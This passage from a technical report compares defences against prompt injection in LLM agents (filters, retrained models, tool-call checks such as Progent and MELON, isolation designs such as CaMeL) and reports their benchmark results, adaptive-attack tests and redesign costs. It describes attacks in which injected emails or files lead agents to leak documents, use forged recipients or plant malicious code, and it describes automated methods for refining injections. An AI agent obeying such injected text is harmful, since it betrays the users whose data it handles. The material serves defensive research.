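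AgentBouncer increased the average time for a task without an attack from 60 to 108 seconds. The cost of model calls rose by 38%, or $0.0036 per task. AgentSentinel increased time by 356% and cost by 364%, because it made an average of 63.7 model calls per task, compared with AgentBouncer's 7.8. AgentBouncer made about 28,000 decisions per task, almost all of them using its rules and stored decisions.

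Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer involved a step that was not clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Some added malicious code to a file that runs when the user opens a terminal. The model's input showed that the program was trying to write to the file, but not the content. Attackers can also influence the model through the task description and the agent's stated reason. Attacks that injected text into the task succeeded 14.1% of the time, twice the rate of the others. The 340 attacks are a fixed set, so attacks tailored to AgentBouncer might succeed more often.

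AgentBouncer does not replace a sandbox either, because it relies on the host's kernel being sound. Joos and Pradel ran the untrusted tools in a separate container so that they could not tamper with AgentBouncer.

When they removed the model and refused everything the 60 rules did not allow, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks. Fixed limits are better suited to predictable work. The script that converts John's report only needs to read one spreadsheet and write one PDF, so a developer can list both files in advance and turn off the network.

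## Comparing a redesign with add-on defences

An add-on can give a working agent some protection without a rebuild. AgentBouncer, the add-on that judges system calls, let through about one in ten attacks on a coding agent. Most other add-ons deal with text and tool calls, and differ mainly in what information is available when they make a decision.

### Where an add-on attaches

#### Filters and delimiters

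An input filter checks tool results before the model reads them. One such filter, PIGuard, is a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions. If it flags the stranger's email in the example of John's report, the agent never reads that email.

Such a filter receives only the text, without the user's request or the agent's next tool call, so it can only classify the text by its wording. This is a problem when a document contains instructions the agent needs, such as "Please log in first" on a checkout page. Every task in the AgentDyn benchmark includes at least one such helpful instruction, and *AgentDyn* reports that PIGuard and a similar filter, ProtectAI, reduced utility to close to zero.

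Filters can also discard too much. Wang and colleagues found that only six of the 41 defences they reviewed narrow an injection down to a passage or a single token. Another 17 act on a whole message or the whole context, so the agent may lose the useful text around the injection.

Spotlighting leaves the text of each tool result in place, but puts delimiters around it and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. The model can still find John's address in the inbox, but it can also still follow the stranger's instructions, because the delimiters work only if the model does what it was told about them. When Wen and colleagues tested Spotlighting on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 35.2% of the time, compared with 30.7% without any defence.

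#### Retrained models

Another option is to train the model to ignore instructions in data. StruQ splits the input into a query and external data, and fine-tunes the model to respond only to the query. SecAlign uses preference training to teach the model to favour answers that follow the user's query over answers that follow an instruction in the data.

A retrained model has more information than a filter, because it reads the request and the email together. But if the training fails in a particular case, nothing else stops the tool call. Wen and colleagues also point out that injections work because of the same instruction-following ability that agents depend on. A developer who uses a hosted model usually can't retrain it and has to rely on the provider. The same limit applies to three defences in the review that look for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity, such as its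 attention to different parts of the input.

#### Tool-call checks

A tool-call check happens after the model proposes a call and before the program runs it. Progent, Task Shield and MELON each check calls differently.

Progent uses a policy that lists the tools the agent may call and restricts their arguments. A developer can write the policy, or a model can generate it from the user's request. Ordinary code then checks each call against the policy. For John's report, the policy has to allow the drive and email tools, which the attacker also needs, so the protection depends on the argument restrictions, such as a list of permitted recipients.

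Progent checks the recipient's address but doesn't record where the agent got it. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contact called Lily. In some tasks the user wants to email her, and in others an injection tells the agent to send her a message the attacker has written. If the list of allowed recipients includes Lily, the attack succeeds, and if it leaves her out, the legitimate tasks fail.

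Task Shield checks whether each proposed call serves the user's stated goal. It should reject a call that forwards the tax documents, because the user asked for something else. A call that sends the annual report to a forged address for John is harder to catch, because it appears to do what the user wanted. As *AutoDojo* notes, Task Shield also assumes the user has specified a goal. A request to "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" gives it little to check a call against.

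MELON tests whether the user's request or the untrusted text is driving the agent. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, describe the method and the settings they used to reproduce it:

1. The agent proposes a tool call in the ordinary way.
2. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked, and stores any tool calls it makes.
3. An embedding model turns the calls into lists of numbers, so that similar calls get similar lists.
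4. MELON compares the proposed call c with the stored calls m, using cosine similarity: cos(c, m) = (c · m) / (‖c‖ ‖m‖). A value of at least 0.8 suggests that the call came from an injection.

MELON would probably catch the stranger's email. Even without the request about John, an agent that followed the email would try to forward the tax documents, and the two calls would match. MELON might miss a forged address for John, because the masked agent has no reason to send the report to anyone. It can also flag legitimate work. For example, if the user asks the agent to follow a README file, the masked agent may carry out the same steps and produce a match.

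### What the review of 41 defences counted

Wang and colleagues collected papers published up to 20 October 2025 and sorted the 41 defences in them by how much a developer must change to use them. Of these, 22 plug in beside the agent's loop, 8 change the structure of the prompt, 4 replace the model and 7 need large changes to the agent. Most published defences therefore leave the loop unchanged.

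They also report that 34 of the 41 defences cannot handle context-dependent tasks because they treat the user's prompt as the only valid source of instructions. This count is a little strict, since it includes at least five defences, among them IsolateGPT, that the review's own table marks as able to handle such tasks with a person's help.

The remaining seven include FIDES, DRIFT, Progent, Task Shield and MELON. This classification is based on how each defence is designed and is weak evidence of how many such tasks it completes. Wang and colleagues' own experiment shows this difference.

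### AgentPI: tasks that depend on what the agent reads

AgentPI is a benchmark of five kinds of context-dependent task, each with a matching attack. Wang and colleagues used it to test eight defences. Four change the prompt, for example by adding delimiters or repeating the user's request. The other four are Progent, Task Shield, MELON and Tool Filter, which removes tools that seem irrelevant to the request before the agent starts.

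| Kind of task | Aim of the attack | Result with Progent and MELON |
|---|---|---|
| The user names the next tool | Make the agent call a different tool | Almost no attacks succeed |
| The agent takes an argument from a tool result, such as an account number | Make the agent extract the attacker's value | Many attacks succeed |
| The request contains an "if" condition | Supply a false fact so that the agent takes the wrong branch | Many attacks succeed |
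| The agent must calculate or compare something | Make it reach the wrong answer | Many attacks succeed |
| The user tells the agent to follow instructions in a file | Add a harmful instruction to the file | Almost no attacks succeed |

The pattern fits what these checks can detect. A call to an unauthorised tool conflicts with a policy or shows up in a masked run. A payment to the wrong account is harder to detect because the agent uses the right tool at the right time, and the error lies in how it arrived at the account number.

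Wang and colleagues are less clear about the size of the failure. They report no significant improvement over an agent with no defence in one place, but elsewhere give attack success rates below 50%, compared with more than 70% without a defence. A drop of that size would be a real improvement, but much too small to rely on.

With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of tasks even when nobody was attacking. Progent was also the fastest defence, at 79% of the undefended agent's run time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to early refusals, which end tasks before the work is done. MELON took 192% of the undefended time because it runs the agent twice, and Task Shield took 311% because a model checks the agent's actions one after another. The four prompt-based defences took between 94% and 105%, but did little for security.

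This experiment is not enough to rank add-ons against redesigns. It used only one model, GPT-4o-mini, which was small even for 2024, and it did not include a full isolation architecture such as CaMeL or IsolateGPT. CaMeL might not have done well on the attacks that Progent and MELON missed, because its policies would block payments to any account number from an untrusted file, even a correct one.

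### AgentSys's comparison on AgentDojo

Wen and colleagues did test both families together. They ran AgentSys, their design with a separate memory for each tool result, against ten other defences on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o-mini. To combine security and utility in one number, they devised a quality score:

quality = utility without an attack × (100 − attack success rate) / 100

For AgentSys, this is 64.36 × 99.22 / 100 = 63.86. They also counted the tokens that each system used over the whole benchmark.

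| Defence | Quality score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.06 | 0.82 million |
| Progent | 58.87 | 2.60 million |
| DRIFT | 57.73 | 2.37 million |
| AgentSys | 63.86 | 3.25 million |
| CaMeL | 29.97 | 6.09 million |

The score places an undefended agent, which fell for 30.7% of attacks, well above CaMeL, which fell for none. It also leaves out how much work the agent completes during an attack. MELON would get 57.1 by the same formula, almost the same as DRIFT, but under attack it completed only 17.4% of the users' tasks, while DRIFT completed 47.9%.

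Weighting security and utility differently would change part of the order. AgentSys beats Progent and DRIFT on both, so it stays ahead of them under any weighting. Progent and DRIFT can swap places if, for instance, the security term is squared, which gives DRIFT 57.0 and Progent 54.7.

Whether AgentSys is better than CaMeL depends on how much damage a successful attack would do. If attackers targeted every request, AgentSys would complete about 19 more tasks per hundred requests than CaMeL but suffer 0.78 successful attacks. CaMeL would then be better if a successful attack did more damage than the value of about 25 completed tasks. If attackers targeted one request in a hundred, that threshold would rise to about 4,400 tasks. One company could therefore reasonably choose AgentSys to summarise newsletters, while another chose CaMeL to make payments.

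IsolateGPT completed only 6.25% of the tasks in this comparison, although it had done nearly as well as the same system without isolation on LangChain's tasks. AgentDojo's tasks are more like office work, and the result may also depend on how the testers divided the tools into apps and answered permission requests. The low score suggests that IsolateGPT may be inflexible, but a single score from a weak model is not enough to establish that.

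### Open-ended tasks are hard for both families

AgentDojo is fairly easy for defences that follow a fixed plan. *AgentDyn* counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing the agent to change its plan along the way. AgentDyn's own 60 tasks all require this and take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

*Evolution Under Fire* reports AgentDyn results for add-ons and redesigns with two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the undefended agent completed 27 of the 60 tasks when nobody attacked. DRIFT completed 9, Progent and MELON 3 each, and CaMeL none. Spotlighting completed 25, but 47% of attacks succeeded.

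A more capable model did not fix this. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the undefended agent completed 41 tasks, while MELON completed 3, Progent 4, and CaMeL and DRIFT none. CaMeL had trouble with tasks whose steps depend on text that its planner cannot read, but it still carried out 13 of 28 short tasks when the user requested them directly.

Add-on defences can therefore also cause severe losses of utility. A tool-call check that blocks every step the user did not specify will fail on the same tasks as a fixed plan. Some newer checks did better. ROPE allows a sensitive argument only if it can trace the value to the user or another trusted source. It completed 18 tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 27 with Qwen, and let through 4% of attacks with both models. Other results depended heavily on the model. ActGuard, which checks each call against the tools the task is likely to need, completed 26 tasks with GPT-4o-mini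 but only 6 with Qwen.

One of the figures looks wrong. With Qwen, 91% of attacks succeeded against Progent, compared with 32% against no defence. A policy that can only block calls should not almost triple the attack success rate, so a fault in the set-up seems more likely than a weakness in Progent.

The researchers' own method produced the best result in the comparison. In this method, a model repeatedly rewrites the program around the agent and keeps promising versions. The version they selected completed 28 tasks with GPT-4o-mini and let through 3% of attacks. But the search used the same benchmark as the final evaluation, so the program may be partly fitted to those tasks.

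### Agent-Sentry: learning what normal looks like

Agent-Sentry is an add-on that tries to avoid both handwritten policies and fixed plans. It learns from earlier runs what the agent normally does, and checks each action in up to three stages:

1. A classifier examines the sequence of tool calls and the source of each argument, but not the meaning of the text. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
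2. If the action is ambiguous, ordinary code looks up its sensitive arguments, such as recipients and account numbers, in a list of values from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action only if it knows the values and can trace them to a trusted source.
3. A model judges any remaining cases, using the user's request, the proposed call and short extracts from the untrusted text.

The first two stages detect that Lily's address came from untrusted text, even though it is on the list. The model then blocks the message because the user did not ask to email anyone.

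Sequeira and colleagues compared Agent-Sentry with Progent and CaMeL on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Agent-Sentry's first stage was either a set of rules or a trained classifier.

| Defence | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, rules fitted to the test runs | 95.1% | 94.3% | 5.46 s |
| Agent-Sentry, rules fitted to other runs | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.46 s |
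| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.30 s |
| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% | 4.26 s |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.60 s |

The top row is the headline result, but its rules were tested on the same runs they had been fitted to. Sequeira and colleagues defend this by arguing that Progent's and CaMeL's policies also draw on full knowledge of the benchmark. A new deployment would look more like the second row, where Progent allows more legitimate work than Agent-Sentry but blocks fewer attacks. When comparing Agent-Sentry with CaMeL, Sequeira and colleagues also combine the 95.1% from the first row with the 4.30 seconds from the third, although no single version achieved both.

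Agent-Sentry's advantage was clearer on a larger set of 5,380 runs that Sequeira and colleagues built themselves. With its trained classifier, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks, while Progent allowed 69.2% and blocked 97.7%. Requests in this set more often include the sensitive detail, such as the account to pay, which makes legitimate calls easier to recognise.

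All of Agent-Sentry's figures come from replaying recorded runs. "Legitimate runs allowed" measures how often Agent-Sentry avoided blocking a task the recorded agent had already completed, which is different from utility. CaMeL writes its own program for each request and cannot replay a recording, so its 31.0% is not strictly comparable.

Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. It checks some of these reports against the text, but an injection that misleads the agent may also corrupt what it reports. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could imitate normal behaviour, for example with a fake invoice that looks genuine apart from the account number. Agent-Sentry does not address attacks that change only what the agent tells the user.

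### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use attacks written before the defence existed. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on prompt injection use automated search to improve their attacks, but all five benchmarks they reviewed rely on fixed templates. A filter can do well on such a benchmark by learning the templates' wording.

*AutoDojo* tests defences against an attacker that revises its injections. A model writes an injection, the defended agent reads it, and the model receives only the injection's success rate. The model uses the scores of earlier attempts to write a new version, up to a small limit on attempts. It has no access to the agent's weights and is not told which defence is in place, so anyone who can post text where an agent will read it could use the method.

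On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. When *AutoDojo* adapted the attacks, the success rate rose against every one of these defences except Progent. PIGuard, for example, blocked all of the fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones.

Stronger attackers succeed more often. *AutoDojo* cites tests by Nasr and colleagues (2026) in which attackers achieved success rates above 90% against many published defences. These attackers had full knowledge of the defence, access to the model's weights and a large amount of computing power. Few attackers have those advantages, and people helped to write many of the attacks, so these rates are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

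Training a model to resist injections does not remove the problem. Kurakin and colleagues found that frontier models resist fixed attacks but still follow adapted ones, which suggests that better models make successful attacks harder but not impossible.

Isolation architectures have had fewer tests of this kind. Wen and colleagues attacked AgentSys with an injection written to get through its text fields, and then with PAIR, a method that refines attacks automatically, much as *AutoDojo* does. The attack success rate rose from 0.78% to 1.43% and then to 2.06%. In the banking tasks, it reached 6.94%. The increase is much smaller than PIGuard's, but the two tests used different attack programs and tasks, so the gap between 2% and 28% is only a rough guide.

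*Evolution Under Fire* adds some weaker evidence. It developed 82 attacks that worked against its own systems, then replayed them against other defences with Qwen. The attacks succeeded 54 times against Spotlighting, 3 times against Progent, and never against MELON, DRIFT or CaMeL. However, the attacks had not been adapted to those defences. MELON also completed only 3 of the 82 user tasks, DRIFT 2 and CaMeL none, and an agent that does so little is hard to exploit whether or not its defence works.

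### What enforcement can and cannot guarantee

The main argument for a redesign is that its protection does not depend on a model resisting the attack. PIGuard, SecAlign and Task Shield all need a model to correctly judge text or actions that an attacker can influence, and the attacker can keep rewording an injection until the model gets it wrong. CaMeL's planner never reads a stranger's email, so no wording can add a step to its plan. This would still hold if attackers had better models, whereas a filter would need retraining.

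Some add-ons are also fragile in ordinary use because they rely on a model's judgement. When Sequeira and colleagues tested the model in Agent-Sentry's third stage by itself, it allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With a prompt they had not tuned, the figures were 82.0% and 75.5%.

Critics can reply that an isolated agent can still fail. Its policies or data labels may be wrong, its quarantined model may return a forged address for John, and its user may approve that address out of habit. An attacker can also exploit the agent's plan without changing it, as Foerster and colleagues did with fake cookie notices.

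These objections are correct, but these failures are narrower than those of an ordinary agent. A forged address can misdirect the report the user wanted to send, but it cannot make CaMeL fetch the tax documents. In an ordinary agent, an injection that gets past a filter can make the agent use any of its tools.

The argument is also more about having ordinary code enforce rules than about redesigning the agent, and an add-on can do that too. Progent, the one defence that held up in *AutoDojo*'s comparison, is such an add-on. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the same information-flow policies stopped every counted attack both in FIDES and in an ordinary agent loop. The redesign mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under those policies. A developer whose agent does a few predictable jobs may therefore get most of the security from strict tool-call rules, and would need a redesign only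 if those rules block too much legitimate work.

The table below compares defences from both families, using GPT-4o-mini. The AgentDojo figures come from Wen and colleagues and the AgentDyn figures from *Evolution Under Fire*, except for PIGuard's utility, which *AgentDyn* describes only as near zero. Overhead is a multiple of an undefended agent's token use, as measured by Wen and colleagues, or of its running time on AgentPI. IsolateGPT's overhead comes from its own tests with GPT-4. A dash means these sources give no figure. The table omits Agent-Sentry because its scores from recorded runs measure something different.

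| Defence | Attack success: AgentDojo / AgentDyn | Utility without an attack: AgentDojo / AgentDyn | Running cost | Integration effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% / 50.4% | 63.5% / 45.0% | 1× | None |
| Spotlighting | 35.2% / 47.0% | 59.9% / 41.7% | About 1× (time) | Change the prompt |
| PIGuard | 0.9%, or 28.0% in *AutoDojo*'s adaptive test / – | 43.3% / near zero | – | Put a classifier in front of the model |
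| Retrained model | – | – | – | Replace the model |
| Progent | 7.2% / 11.8% | 63.4% / 5.0% | 3.2× (tokens) | Check tool calls; write and maintain policies |
| Task Shield | – | – | 3.1× (time) | Add a model that checks tool calls |
| MELON | 0.9% / 0% | 57.6% / 5.0% | 1.9× (time) | Check tool calls; run the agent a second time |
| DRIFT | 1.3% / 2.0% | 58.5% / 15.0% | 2.9× (tokens) | Add a planner, a validator and an injection isolator |
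| AgentSys | 0.8% / – | 64.4% / – | 4.0× (tokens) | Replace the loop with a main agent and workers |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 30.0% / 0% | 7.4× (tokens) | Replace the loop with an interpreter; label data and write policies |
| IsolateGPT | 0% / – | 6.3% / – | 1.85× (money) | Rebuild the agent as a hub and spokes; declare data types for every app |

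## Estimating and carrying out the redesign

To budget for a redesign such as replacing the agent's loop with an interpreter, a team needs to know which parts of its agent would change and what the new version would cost to run. Both depend on what the agent reads and what it can do, so the first step is to list these.

### Inputs, secrets and irreversible actions

Sequeira and colleagues sort an agent's tools into three groups, and this sorting works well as a first step. Trusted retrieval tools return data that the agent's own system controls, such as the user's contacts and drafts. Untrusted retrieval tools return text that outsiders can write, such as emails and attachments. Action tools have effects outside the agent, such as sending or deleting an email.

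Sorting whole tools is too coarse for some agents. If the email program saves every sender as a contact, an attacker can add an address to the contact list by sending one message. A cloud drive holds both the user's files and files that strangers have shared. The list should therefore record who can write each field that a tool returns. It should also cover text that reaches the model without a tool call, such as app descriptions and notes saved from earlier sessions.

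The secrets include credentials as well as documents. The test for an action is whether anyone could undo its effect, and some tools unexpectedly fail it. Creating a calendar event may email every participant, and fetching a web page can send an attacker data in the page's address. Some actions also take more than one step. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of approval and cancellation controls in agent frameworks, gives the example of a payment that must be authorised and then captured. The team has to decide which of these steps should wait for the user.

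Each action also has arguments that an attacker would want to control. Sequeira and colleagues list 21 kinds of these arguments for seven agents, including recipients, account numbers and passwords. Software can compare 16 of the 21 with values from earlier legitimate runs. The other five are amounts, one-time passwords, web addresses, message text and file content. Their values are often new, so a list of known values cannot cover them.

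For the office assistant that emails John the annual report, the list might begin like this:

| Untrusted inputs | Secrets | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Tax documents | Sending an email |
| Files that other people have shared | The rest of the inbox | Sharing a file from the drive |
| App descriptions | Access tokens for the drive and inbox | Permanently deleting a message |
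| Notes saved from earlier sessions | Passwords stored on the machine | Running a script that can use the network |

### Finding the paths and cutting them

A path is any route by which an untrusted input could influence an irreversible action. An ordinary agent has a single context, so every untrusted input has a path to every irreversible action. An agent with 10 tools that return untrusted text and 12 that take irreversible actions therefore has 120 paths. Sorting the actions into four groups (sending data out, moving money, destroying data and running code) reduces these to 40 pairs of input tool and action group.

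Logs of past requests show which of these pairs legitimate work needs, and the team can close the others without losing any of that work. For the pairs that stay open, it matters whether the input could change which action the agent takes or only supply a false value, such as a forged address for John, because a fixed plan prevents only the first.

The smallest change is often to remove a tool or narrow the agent's access. An assistant that nobody uses to delete mail doesn't need the delete tool, and one that only sends reports from a single folder can have a credential for that folder alone. Only the paths that remain after these removals need separation inside the agent.

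| Remaining path | Smallest separation that cuts it | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| One app's description changes how the agent uses another app | A separate context for each app, or a plan written before the model reads any descriptions | Slower requests when apps work together |
| An email makes the agent choose a different action, and the agent has only a few kinds of task | Tool-call rules for those tasks | Refusals when a task changes before the rules do |
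| An email makes the agent choose a different action, and the tasks vary but a planner can foresee the steps | A planner that does not read emails | Tasks that need an unforeseen step fail |
| An email supplies a recipient or account number | Labels that record the source, with approval for untrusted values | Approval requests for correct values too |
| A script reads private files or contacts a server | A sandbox with only the task's files and no network | Scripts that need downloads fail |
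| The user wants the agent to follow instructions in an outside file | A separate agent without secrets or outside accounts | Someone has to check the result before using it elsewhere |

The last row describes a compromise for tasks such as following a README. The separate agent can still do the work badly, but it holds little worth stealing and cannot act in the user's name.

A team should also estimate how many of its tasks the separation would break, because published averages hide large differences between agents. In Sequeira and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL scored 31.0% overall, but it completed 65.0% of the legitimate tasks for the Slack agent, 52.8% for the office workspace and 50.0% for banking. It completed only 5.9% for travel and none for the GitHub, shopping and daily-life agents. A stronger planner than GPT-4o-mini would probably raise some of these scores.

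The version of Agent-Sentry with a trained classifier also did worse on the GitHub and shopping agents, even though Agent-Sentry does not use a fixed plan. It allowed 91.8% and 93.7% of their legitimate runs, compared with at least 97.0% for each of the other five agents. Sequeira and colleagues explain that legitimate actions by these two agents often use values from untrusted text, such as a GitHub issue or a product listing.

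As a quick check, the team can count how many of a hundred past requests needed a recipient, an account number or a next step from untrusted text. An agent with strict separation will refuse most of these requests or send them to the user for approval. If the count is five, a redesign is plausible, but if it is fifty, the team probably needs a different separation.

### What has to change in the agent

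The loop is only one of seven parts that need work.

| Part | What changes | What teams may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Ordinary code runs the planner and the quarantined model separately | Follow-up questions, which need results from the previous request |
| Tool interfaces | Each tool declares its input and output types and whether it acts | Tools that appear only to read but also change something |
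| Memory | Saved text keeps the label of its source | Summaries that lose the label |
| Error handling | The agent can continue after a refusal | Error messages that contain an outsider's text |
| Approval screens | The user sees the action, the exact value and where it came from | Long text that hides the important part |
| Logs | The system records labels, refusals and permitted actions | Secrets copied into the log |
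| Tests | Attacks and ordinary tasks run after every change | Old tests that expect a particular order of calls |

Memory and error handling need particular care because either can undo the separation without anyone noticing. If the quarantined model summarises a stranger's email and the agent saves the summary as an unlabelled note, the planner may later read it as trusted text. The planner also needs error information to repair a failed program, but the error message may quote the document that caused the failure. Ordinary code should therefore pass on only the type of error, such as "no address found".

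Refusals can be simpler. In Khan's test integrations, a refused action comes back to the agent as an ordinary result meaning "not performed", which needed no code beyond the check that permits the action. The agent still has to respond sensibly, for instance by telling the user that the report has not gone out.

The developer also has to plan for retries. If the connection fails just after the agent emails John, the agent may try again and send the report twice. Khan's gate, a separate program that must admit each action before it happens, refuses a second attempt with the same identifier as the first. The developer must therefore give each action an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries it. Some frameworks create a new identifier for each attempt, which defeats the check.

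### Migrating in stages

If the team replaced all seven parts at once, it would have no protection until the end and couldn't easily tell which change broke a task. The following order gives some benefit at each stage, so the team can stop when the remaining risk is acceptable.

1. **Record the actions.** Send every action through a wrapper that writes a log entry and then allows it. The team gets an audit trail and finds out which tools legitimate requests use.
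2. **Close the other routes.** Block direct network access from the tools and move credentials out of their reach. A tool that bypasses the wrapper then stops working.
3. **Enforce rules on the worst actions.** Start with payments, messages to new recipients and permanent deletions.
4. **Move one predictable workflow.** Build the separated version for a task such as sending a named report to a known contact, while other requests stay on the old loop.
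5. **Move other workflows one at a time.** Give open-ended work to a separate agent with few permissions.
6. **Remove the old loop's credentials.** Until this happens, an attacker can use any request that still goes through the old loop.

The second stage is important because a forgotten wrapper causes no error by itself. Khan points out that the action goes ahead unchecked. If the operating system blocks all network traffic except to the gate, the same mistake makes the tool fail the first time it runs, and a developer can fix it like any other bug. The network block does not catch tools that act through shared files or other programs on the same machine, so those tools need their own sandbox limits.

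The third and fourth stages need different tests. The team can run a tool-call rule against the log from the first stage to see how many legitimate calls it would have blocked. Sequeira and colleagues tested Progent this way. A design like CaMeL replaces the loop that produced the log, so the team has to run the new design live on a copy of its data, with a test server that captures outgoing emails.

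The later stages may also prove unnecessary, if the rules from the third stop the serious attacks without blocking much legitimate work.

### Acceptance tests

The team should agree on the tests before the fourth stage, so that nobody adjusts the standard to fit the new system. The tests need to include planted secrets, adaptive attacks and many ordinary tasks.

#### Planted secrets

A planted secret is a unique string that should never leave the system. The team puts one in the tax documents and others in saved notes and credential files, then looks for them in outgoing messages, network requests and tool arguments. An agent might leak information in different words, so the documents should also contain invented facts, such as a false revenue figure, that a person would recognise in a paraphrase.

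*Evolution Under Fire* describes a related test for whether an injection changed what the agent did. The researchers added a unique string to the attacker's text and counted an attack as successful only if that string later appeared in a tool call, not just in a retrieved document or the final answer. They repeated the test with a harmless version of the inserted text to confirm that the attack had caused the failure. A team can use the same control to separate failures caused by injections from tasks that the agent gets wrong anyway.

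#### Attacks that adapt

The search for new attacks should start from cases where the agent completes the user's task and resists the existing attack. *Evolution Under Fire* used this rule to exclude refusals and crashes, which reveal little about a defence. One model studied the agent's behaviour and earlier attempts, and another wrote a new injection. The user's request, the tools and the scoring stayed the same.

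The search found 101 different attacks that succeeded. The researchers kept only the 82 in which the agent also finished the user's task. A company should keep all 101, since a stolen document is just as damaging when the task fails. The 82 are especially worrying, though, because the user would see a completed task and have no reason to investigate.

Teams should also save attacks from earlier versions of their system, because an injection that succeeded against one version may also succeed against the next. Of the 82 attacks, 43 achieved the attacker's goal against all four other agent programs tested.

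#### Ordinary tasks

In addition to AgentDojo's three scores, the team should measure the share of the attacker's goals that the agent can carry out when the user asks for them directly. If the agent refuses to forward a file for a stranger but also cannot forward one for the user, the separation has removed a function. Runs that crash should count as invalid rather than secure.

A small test can make a design look safer than it is. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A team would need about 300 attacks, all unsuccessful, to conclude that the rate is below 1%, and the conclusion would cover only attacks like the ones in the test.

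Measuring a modest loss of utility takes even more cases. Suppose the old and new agents each complete about 80% of tasks, and the team gives them separate samples of n tasks. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

With 100 tasks, this is 5.7 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real loss of five points. With 1,000 tasks, it falls to 1.8 points. Giving both agents the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise.

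A language model can help write the tasks. Sequeira and colleagues had one propose requests for their seven agents and checked each request by running it. This produced 757 different tasks, to which they added 3,734 reworded versions. They used all versions of a task either for fitting or for testing, never for both. Otherwise the system could have scored well on a test request because it had been fitted to an almost identical one.

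### What is known about the effort

The most specific figures come from Khan, who connected the gate to six agent frameworks. Any redesign has to send the agent's actions through a controlled interface in much the same way, although the gate itself is not an isolation architecture. The wrapper took 22 lines of Python in each of four frameworks and 42 lines in LangGraph's JavaScript version, which needs more code to read messages from a network connection. Each complete test integration had 198 to 236 lines, including the test scenarios. Khan did not have to change any framework's source code.

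These programs were small tests whose actions Khan already knew. In a real codebase, someone has to find every tool with a side effect, which Khan calls "the true integration cost". An automatic code checker helped by flagging direct calls to listed functions, but it cannot follow calls determined at runtime or see inside third-party libraries.

Porting a complete defence can take almost no work or prove impractical, depending on the interfaces. *Evolution Under Fire* ran CaMeL's published code on AgentDyn after changing only the name of a model, because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, which CaMeL already supported. It left CaMeL out of its tests on Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 cases and 349 simulated environments. That benchmark gives each defence a single general-purpose connection to a model, and CaMeL's interpreter and policies would not fit without replacing the core of the design.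 The paper also left out ROPE, which would have needed a new list of sensitive arguments and source tracking for all 349 environments.

A company's agent will probably resemble Agent-SafetyBench more than AgentDyn in this respect, because nobody designed its tools with CaMeL in mind.

Policies add recurring work. Progent's developers had released policies for the four AgentDojo agents, but Sequeira and colleagues had to write policies by hand for three others. They also updated the lists of allowed and blocked values for their larger set of requests, but the share of legitimate runs that Progent allowed still fell from 94.4% to 38.9% for the office workspace and from 94.1% to 9.0% for the travel agent. The tools were the same, but the requests were more varied. People who know Progent better might have written better policies, and Sequeira and colleagues were comparing it with their own system.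 Even so, a company's first policies will probably fit its test requests better than later user requests.

IsolateGPT's prototype also leaves out work that a product would need. Wu and colleagues built it on two existing frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and describe its permission model as preliminary. They treat a fuller permission model and the design of the user interface as a separate problem.

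None of these studies measured the effort of a redesign in person-months. Their line counts show that the connecting code can be short, but a team has to estimate the rest of the work from its own tools and tasks.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a company's office assistant has 40 tools and handles 100,000 requests a month, at a model cost of $0.05 each. The company is considering a design similar to IsolateGPT. All the inputs below are assumptions, except the 1.85-times model cost, which comes from IsolateGPT's own test.

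The build takes 200 person-days:

- 60 days for 6,000 lines of new core code, at 100 finished lines a day
- 40 days to examine and adapt the tools, at one day each
- 30 days to write the first policies
- 30 days for memory, error handling, approval screens and logs
- 40 days for acceptance tests and review

A person-day costs $800, and the company spreads the build cost over 24 months. Users' time costs $40 an hour.

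| Cost | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 200 days × $800 / 24 | $6,667 |
| Policy upkeep | 4 days × $800 | $3,200 |
| Extra model use | 100,000 × $0.05 × 0.85 | $4,250 |
| Approvals | 10,000 requests × 10 seconds, at $40 an hour | $1,111 |
| Lost tasks | 5,000 tasks × $2 | $10,000 |
| Total | | $25,228 |

The estimate for lost tasks assumes that the new agent completes 5 percentage points fewer requests than the old one, and that a person needs three minutes to do each lost task by hand. The number of approvals is a guess, because IsolateGPT's security test counted permission dialogs only for attacks. If every request needed one approval, the monthly cost of approvals would rise from $1,111 to $11,111.

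On these assumptions, the redesign pays for itself if it avoids more than about $25,200 of losses a month, or $303,000 a year. To turn this into a threshold for a single attack, let A be the number of attempts a month, p₀ and p₁ the attack success rates before and after the redesign, L the average loss from a successful attack, and C the monthly cost. The redesign pays when

A × (p₀ − p₁) × L > C

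With 100 attempts a month, a redesign that cuts the success rate from 30% to 1% prevents 29 successful attacks, and it pays for itself if the average loss per successful attack exceeds $870. If a tool-call check has already reduced the rate to 7%, the redesign prevents only six more, and the threshold rises to about $4,200. The company should therefore compare the redesign with the best add-on it could use, not with an unprotected agent. If the redesign replaces the add-on, the company can also subtract the add-on's running cost from the cost of the redesign.

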